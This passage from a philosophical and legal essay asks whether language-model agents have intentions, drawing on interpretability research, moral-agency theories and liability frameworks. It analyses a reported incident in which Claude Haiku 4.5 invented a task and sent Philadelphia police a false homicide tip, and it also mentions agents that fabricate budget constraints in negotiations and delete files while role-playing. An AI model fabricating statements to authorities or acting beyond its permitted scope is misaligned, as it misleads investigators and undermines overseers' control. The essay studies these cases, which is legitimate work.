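Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are sceptical about the evidence from inside models. They consider it too fragile to use the common method of listing the typical features of a belief or an intention, looking for an internal state that has them, and concluding that the model has that attitude. One probe, trained on affirmative sentences, seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, but it failed on sentences containing a negation. Probes of the Othello network gave very different results depending on whether researchers looked for black and white squares or for "mine" and "yours".

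A probe may also fail to distinguish attitudes that resemble each other. A lawyer can accept her client's story for the purposes of a trial without believing it. To find out whether she believes it, we would watch what she says and does outside court, where less depends on it. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes are fine-grained enough to distinguish acceptance from belief in a model. They want researchers to start with behaviour across many realistic settings and use internal methods in support.

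Their worry also applies to the rabbit. Claude learned by predicting text, so the state might be an expectation that the line will end in "rabbit" rather than a plan to end it that way. The two are hard to tell apart in a system whose predictions become its output. The example of the detective and the customer suggests an experiment in which researchers force an awkward word into the middle of the line, so that "rabbit" no longer follows easily. If the state gave way to another ending, it would behave like the detective's list, which changes to match the facts. If Claude instead found words that led back to "rabbit", the state would behave like the customer's list.

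The objection is stronger against reading states than against changing them. The maze study supports this, since the probe recovered a usable map from a layer, but altering that layer did not change the model's moves. Suppressing the state for "rabbit", by contrast, changes the line whatever we call the state. Function vectors also work across many kinds of prompt, which is some of the variety that Friedman and Duede ask for. A weakness of the rhyme experiment is that the researchers traced the connections between states in a simplified replacement for the model, so the accuracy of their account of how "rabbit" became active depends on how closely the replacement matches the model.

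Behaviour can be unreliable evidence too, as the CoinRun agents and Block's lookup table show. Friedman and Duede are right that internal findings need checking against behaviour in varied settings, but that doesn't make behaviour decisive.

### The model, the character and the running agent

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires, and they associate this concern with Murray Shanahan. A small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently. Shanahan has suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The same chatbot might seek treasure when asked to play a pirate and want quiet when asked to play a librarian. If one sentence can replace an aim, the aim seems to belong to the character rather than to the model.

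Some of this sensitivity is harmless, because people's aims also change when someone gives them a new job. Sensitivity to changes that should not matter is more worrying, and the evidence on it is mixed. Rotating a maze did not change GPT-OSS-20B's performance, but a useless key misled it. The models in the block-building study ranked roughly the same across tasks, but the ranking measured how fully they pursued a goal, not which goals they would adopt under another prompt.

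Acting is also an imperfect comparison. An actor who plays a burglar doesn't intend to steal anything and takes nothing. If he took silver from a real house, staying in character would be no defence. Similarly, an agent that is "playing" a ruthless system administrator and has access to the files actually deletes them. Role-play may explain where an aim came from, but the aim can still guide what happens. The comparison does raise the useful question of whether something with aims of its own is playing the role.

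Goldstein and Levinstein mention one possible answer, that a stable goal such as pleasing the user explains all the different performances. If so, what a model says may differ from what it believes, and the instability would be evidence of lying. But almost any polite answer fits the goal of pleasing the user, so testing the hypothesis requires cases in which pleasing the user and doing the task well call for different actions. The detour to the useless key is not such a case, because it neither pleased the user nor helped with the task.

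They also suggest that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess, for example, would want to win and have no interest in poetry. This makes unstable aims across sessions less of a problem, since separate agents need not share aims, but it requires an account of what the agent is.

An agent's intentions can hardly belong to the stored model. The same weights can run thousands of sessions at once, and two of those sessions may be playing opposite sides of the same chess game. If the intentions belonged to the stored model, it would intend both White and Black to win. The stored model more plausibly has lasting tendencies, such as seeking out keys, which are more like temperament than plans.

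The character a chatbot plays is also a poor candidate for the bearer of intentions. Sherlock Holmes intends to catch the thief, but his intention causes nothing outside the story. If an aim we ascribe to a chatbot's character has effects, they come from some state of the system producing the character. Saying that the character has the intention is then either fiction or a loose description of that system.

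If a language-model system has intentions anywhere, they most likely belong to the running agent, which consists of the model, the text so far, the tools, any memory file and the loop that connects them. The running agent contains the plan, carries it out and receives the results. Lin observes that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each step is still a prediction of the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly distinguish the model from the system built from it, asking about representation mainly in language models and about action mainly in chatbots.

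A language-model agent's boundaries are less definite than a person's. Someone can copy the text containing its plan halfway through a task and run both copies, creating two agents with the same past, each intending to book the last room in the same hotel. Someone can also replace the model with a different one that continues from the same plan. We could say that the original intention has survived, or that a new agent has taken it over, as a nurse starting a shift does after reading the notes. An experimenter could test how much the plan depends on the model and on the text by changing either one while keeping the other fixed.

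## Responsibility and legal intent without an answer about minds

People blame someone who throws a vase at a wall more than someone who trips and breaks it, because only the first meant to break it. Many legal rules make the same distinction. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, ranks four kinds of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The same death can be murder, a lesser crime or no crime, depending on which of these the prosecution can prove.

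Legal rules that depend on intent are hard to apply to language-model agents. The people who build and run an agent often didn't intend the particular thing it did, and it is unclear whether the agent itself intended it. Courts and companies have to deal with these cases before anyone settles whether machines can have intentions.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 visited randomly selected web pages, made up an example task for each one and carried it out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model filled in and submitted the form as though it were a possible witness. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the message ended up as spam and never reached investigators. The police found out in October, when Anthropic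 told them.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms in general. The tip mentioned a person matching "the description", although the site gave no description of the killer. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its own logs on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses several kinds of incident and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

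If a person had sent this tip, we would ask whether she wanted to mislead the police or was only being thoughtless. The same question is hard to answer about the model, which may have represented the police as readers who would act on the tip, or may only have produced the sort of text people usually put in such forms. Following the earlier test for separating aims from side effects, researchers could give the model the same form and tell it that nobody will read the submission. If it still wrote the same tip, misleading the police was probably not part of its reason for writing.

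### Whether a computer can be a moral agent

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent doesn't need mental states. They define an agent as a system that is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside prompt), and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules it follows). Such an agent is a moral agent if it can cause good or harm.

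Whether a system has these features depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of details an observer takes into account. A learning program looks adaptable to someone who sees only its moves, but it may seem to follow one fixed rule to someone who reads the code. Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. An artificial agent can be the source of a wrong, and people can correct it or switch it off, even if it doesn't deserve blame.

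Claude Haiku 4.5 was interactive in the Philadelphia case, and fairly autonomous, since it made up its own task. It was adaptable only if we count the text it had read as part of the system, because that text changed how it responded while the stored network stayed the same. On that description, Floridi and Sanders could call it a moral agent that did something wrong, and the appropriate response would be to modify or restrict it. Anthropic has done both, by changing its training and turning off live internet access in its internal evaluations.

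The weakest premise in Floridi and Sanders's argument is that an agent is a *moral* agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without prompting, adapts, and can cause good or harm. Bacteria that develop drug resistance meet these conditions and kill people, but nobody thinks they do wrong. Floridi and Sanders can answer that calling bacteria moral agents does not mean blaming them. But then "moral agent" means little more than an adaptable source of good or harm, and it is still unclear whom to blame.

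Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems*, a 2006 paper, denies that computers are moral agents but also denies that they are morally neutral. She takes five conditions for action from traditional moral philosophy:

1. The agent has internal mental states, one of which is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
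5. The effect is on someone who can be harmed or helped.

Johnson thinks that computers can meet the last four conditions but not the first. To explain what an intending to act adds, she imagines that John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and that each sees a gun within reach. Only John shoots her. The difference is John's intending to act, which Johnson thinks comes from his freedom.

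Computers have what Johnson calls intentionality because their designers set them up to respond in certain ways. Her use of the word is closer to derived purpose than to aboutness in general. She compares computers to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and learns better ways to infect them. The designer, the program and the user act together, and the designer and user take a risk if they don't fully understand what they have released.

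In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was both designer and user. Johnson's account implies that the company shares in the act, even though nobody there wanted a false tip, because it let a system that could submit forms operate on live websites. This seems right but incomplete. A landmine's designer decides what will set it off, whereas nobody at Anthropic decided that a page about a murder should lead to an invented sighting.

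Freedom is the weakest part of Johnson's argument. Some computers behave unpredictably, and she says we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. If we can't know, she isn't entitled to conclude that computers "can never be" moral agents. The example of John and Jack doesn't require freedom either. The only difference between them may be that John has settled on shooting and Jack has not, and settling a choice is a functional role that a machine's state might fill.

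Thomas M. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, accepts much of this picture of action but thinks that a computer could meet the first condition. (He is not the William Powers who tested people with moving bars.) His argument has four steps:

1. Something is a moral agent if it acts for its own reasons and thereby harms or benefits someone who matters morally.
2. Reasons are made up of intentional states, such as beliefs, desires and plans.
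3. Human reasons emerge from a purely physical brain, though no reason is identical with a particular brain state.
4. So nothing in principle prevents the physical states of a computer from giving rise to reasons of its own.

Suppose a computer kills a man called Jones. One of its states represents Jones as being at certain coordinates, another represents that Jones is to be killed, and a third is a command to use lethal force. Thomas Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states caused the death in the normal running of the software, but not if an electrical surge had set off the weapon.

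His weakest premise is that a computer's states could count as its *own* reasons. He says he can think of no evidence anyone could have that these states are not meaningful to the computer, and adds that we can't inspect other people's reasons directly either. But a lack of evidence against a claim doesn't support it, and we have grounds for ascribing reasons to other people, such as their similarity to us, that don't extend to computers. Researchers can now show that a model's internal state caused an action by altering the state and seeing what changes, as they did with the state for "rabbit", but such experiments can't show that the state meant anything to the model.

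He also argues that intentional states don't require consciousness, because a book has content and is not conscious. But he distinguishes internal intentional states from external ones, which people put into artefacts such as sentences and maps, and a book has only the external kind. To support his claim, he needs an example of something that has internal intentional states but is not conscious.

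His account doesn't settle the case of the false tip until someone finds out which of the model's states produced it. Even if the model acted for reasons of its own, the tip may not meet his definition, because it doesn't seem to have harmed or helped anyone.

Whether a system can do wrong is a different question from whether people can wrong it. Thomas Powers thinks that a computer could be a moral agent without having interests that count morally, which Floridi and Sanders dismissed as unrealistic. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, also holds that moral agents without experience would have no such interests, and argues that we should sometimes prefer conscious decision-makers for this reason. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that a system may not need experience to have interests. According to one leading theory, a person's life goes well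 to the extent that their desires are satisfied. If the theory is true and some language agents have desires, things can go well or badly for those agents even if they feel nothing. Supporters of the theory can cite a man who wants a faithful wife and never suspects that his wife is deceiving him. His life seems to go worse because of the deception, although it feels the same to him. But he can feel things, so the case doesn't show that desires matter in a being that never feels anything. Having a goal is not enough, since a thermostat isn't harmed when someone leaves a window open. Goals without experience could therefore give a system interests only if some of them are real desires and satisfying desires matters in itself, and the second condition is especially hard to test using examples about people.

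### Judging the people who use the software

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do. They worry that companies could escape liability by using software wherever the law requires an intention. To prevent this, they propose using two existing legal devices.

The first approach is to ascribe an intention whether or not one exists. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as injuries, if someone knows that a result is substantially certain, he is treated as if he had wanted it. By this standard, a commander who bombs a factory knowing that people nearby will die intends their deaths. Ayres and Balkin similarly propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

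The second device is an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. When a rule for people requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether those who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. A company could not lower its duty of care by replacing a human employee with a program.

They defend this difference in treatment by explaining why the law ever requires proof of a person's mental state. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant understood he was putting others in fear. Without this requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of breaking the law by mistake. Programs have no liberty to protect, and they don't censor themselves out of fear.

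An AI company that feared lawsuits could make its model refuse useful requests, depriving users of answers they wanted. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse someone who maliciously defames a public figure just because others want to listen. That is true, but it doesn't show that listeners would lose nothing if the law held AI to a stricter standard.

Ayres and Balkin give an example that resembles the false tip, in which someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes and it makes some up. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. A court would ask whether its designers had chosen the training material carefully, tested the model, filtered harmful output, and kept fixing problems as they arose.

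In the Philadelphia case, their approach would judge Anthropic's conduct without considering the model's mind. The company had banned destructive submissions and had itself disclosed the incident, which would count in its favour. But it had also let a model act on live sites without banning form submissions, and it took more than two months to notice the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". On 30 July, twelve days after the tip, Anthropic published a report on incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The company could argue that the tip was hard to foresee in mid-July, but after that report it had more reason to search its other logs. A negligence claim would normally also require someone who had suffered harm, and it is hard to see who that would be.

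### Five factors for attributing intent

Gervais and Nay think Ayres and Balkin underestimate how far the law has already separated intent from what is in anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. A corporation has no mind, but it can commit crimes because courts attribute its employees' knowledge and intentions to it.

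Gervais and Nay distinguish three layers of questions. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights and duties. Attribution concerns when the law should treat conduct as intentional and who answers for it. Governance concerns practical arrangements such as regulation and insurance. They would not make AI systems legal persons, partly because people could then shift blame onto something that nobody can meaningfully punish. They would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or company behind it, much as an employer answers for what employees do at work.

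They support this with two experiments. In the first, an agent had to set up a web server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In fifty trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times, and they invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. The second result is more relevant to Philadelphia because it suggests that agents may make false statements nobody asked for. A company that knows about such results can less easily claim that the next false statement was unforeseeable.

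Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional. The false tip would do well on some and badly on others:

| Factor | How it applies to the false tip |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Strong: the model chose the task and wrote the tip |
| Persistence towards a goal | Weak: it submitted one form, apparently without meeting an obstacle |
| Inducing people to rely on it | Weak: police rely on tips, but Anthropic did not design the model to win their trust, and nobody relied on this one |
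| Opacity | Unclear: the logs record the tip but may not explain why the model invented a sighting |
| Context | Strong: the form was for a murder case, although the page came up at random |

The proposal includes no method for weighing the factors, so two judges could reasonably disagree. Gervais and Nay would probably attribute the tip to Anthropic in a civil case. They hold that whoever delegates a broad task bears the risk of how the agent carries it out, and the model's instructions left it free to submit forms. In a criminal case, they would ask whether anyone at the company had consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, not whether the model had a guilty mind. The published facts don't establish that anyone at the company did so.

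### Scoring an agent's conduct

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* would give courts and regulators a numerical score for a system's intentionality. Evaluators rate the system's purpose, foresight, volition (acting on its own initiative), temporal commitment and coherence from 0 to 4, then average the five ratings. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 begin at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. Systems at higher levels require closer human oversight.

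The paper intends evaluators to run a system through many tasks, so scoring one incident can only illustrate the method. The model kept to its task within a single session, which suggests 2 for purpose. It launched a task and used a website by itself, which suggests 3 for volition. The task took only a few steps, so temporal commitment gets 1. Coherence might get 2, because the tip made sense apart from the missing description. If the model foresaw nothing beyond the form's being sent, foresight gets 1, and the average is

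(2 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.8

The model would then be at level 1, where standard monitoring is sufficient according to the paper. But the tip also asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant. An evaluator who took this as a sign that the model anticipated a reply could raise foresight to 2, which would bring the average to 2.0 and the model to level 2. At moderate levels, the paper recommends safeguards such as approval checkpoints. Requiring a person to approve each submission would probably have stopped the tip, so a dispute over the foresight score could decide whether the company needed that safeguard.

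In the average, higher foresight also counts as a reason for more oversight, but much of the danger in this case came from a model that acted on its own initiative with little sign of foresight. The separate scores are more useful. The paper suggests restricting what a system may start on its own if it scores high on volition and commitment but low on foresight. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the scale. Because the scores depend only on behaviour, Block's lookup table would score the same as a thinking person.

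### Whether legal intent is evidence of a real intention

A court's decision to treat conduct as intentional is not evidence that an intention exists. The court in *Lucy v. Zehmer* would have enforced the sale even if Zehmer had been joking, so its ruling doesn't show that he was serious. Likewise, the reasons for holding a company to its AI agent's promises, such as protecting those who relied on them, apply equally whether or not the agent intended anything. Gervais and Nay accept this, writing that their factors "do not establish intent metaphysically". Ayres and Balkin's phrase "without intentions" is not evidence that programs lack intentions either, since they assume this and their rules would work just as well if the assumption were false.

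Some of the behaviour that courts examine may be evidence of intention. Gervais and Nay point out that criminal courts infer purpose from persistence and from changes of method after a setback. When jurors hear that a man tried three locked doors before breaking a window, they conclude that he meant to get in. But they already assume that he can have intentions, and they use his behaviour only to work out which one he had. Gervais and Nay need the inference to show more than this about a machine, because it is still in dispute whether an agent can have intentions at all. The same persistence therefore supports a weaker conclusion about an agent. The fifty server trials are good evidence that the agent had a stable goal, but they don't show that some internal state committed it to that goal.

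The false tip is even weaker evidence because it is only one message. Gervais and Nay want regulators to be able to require logs, records of software versions and reviews after an incident. Such rules could indirectly help researchers learn more from these incidents. With the log and the same version of the model, researchers could repeat the Philadelphia task on a copy of the page. They could change who would read the form or what would happen to the tip, and see whether the model still invented a witness.
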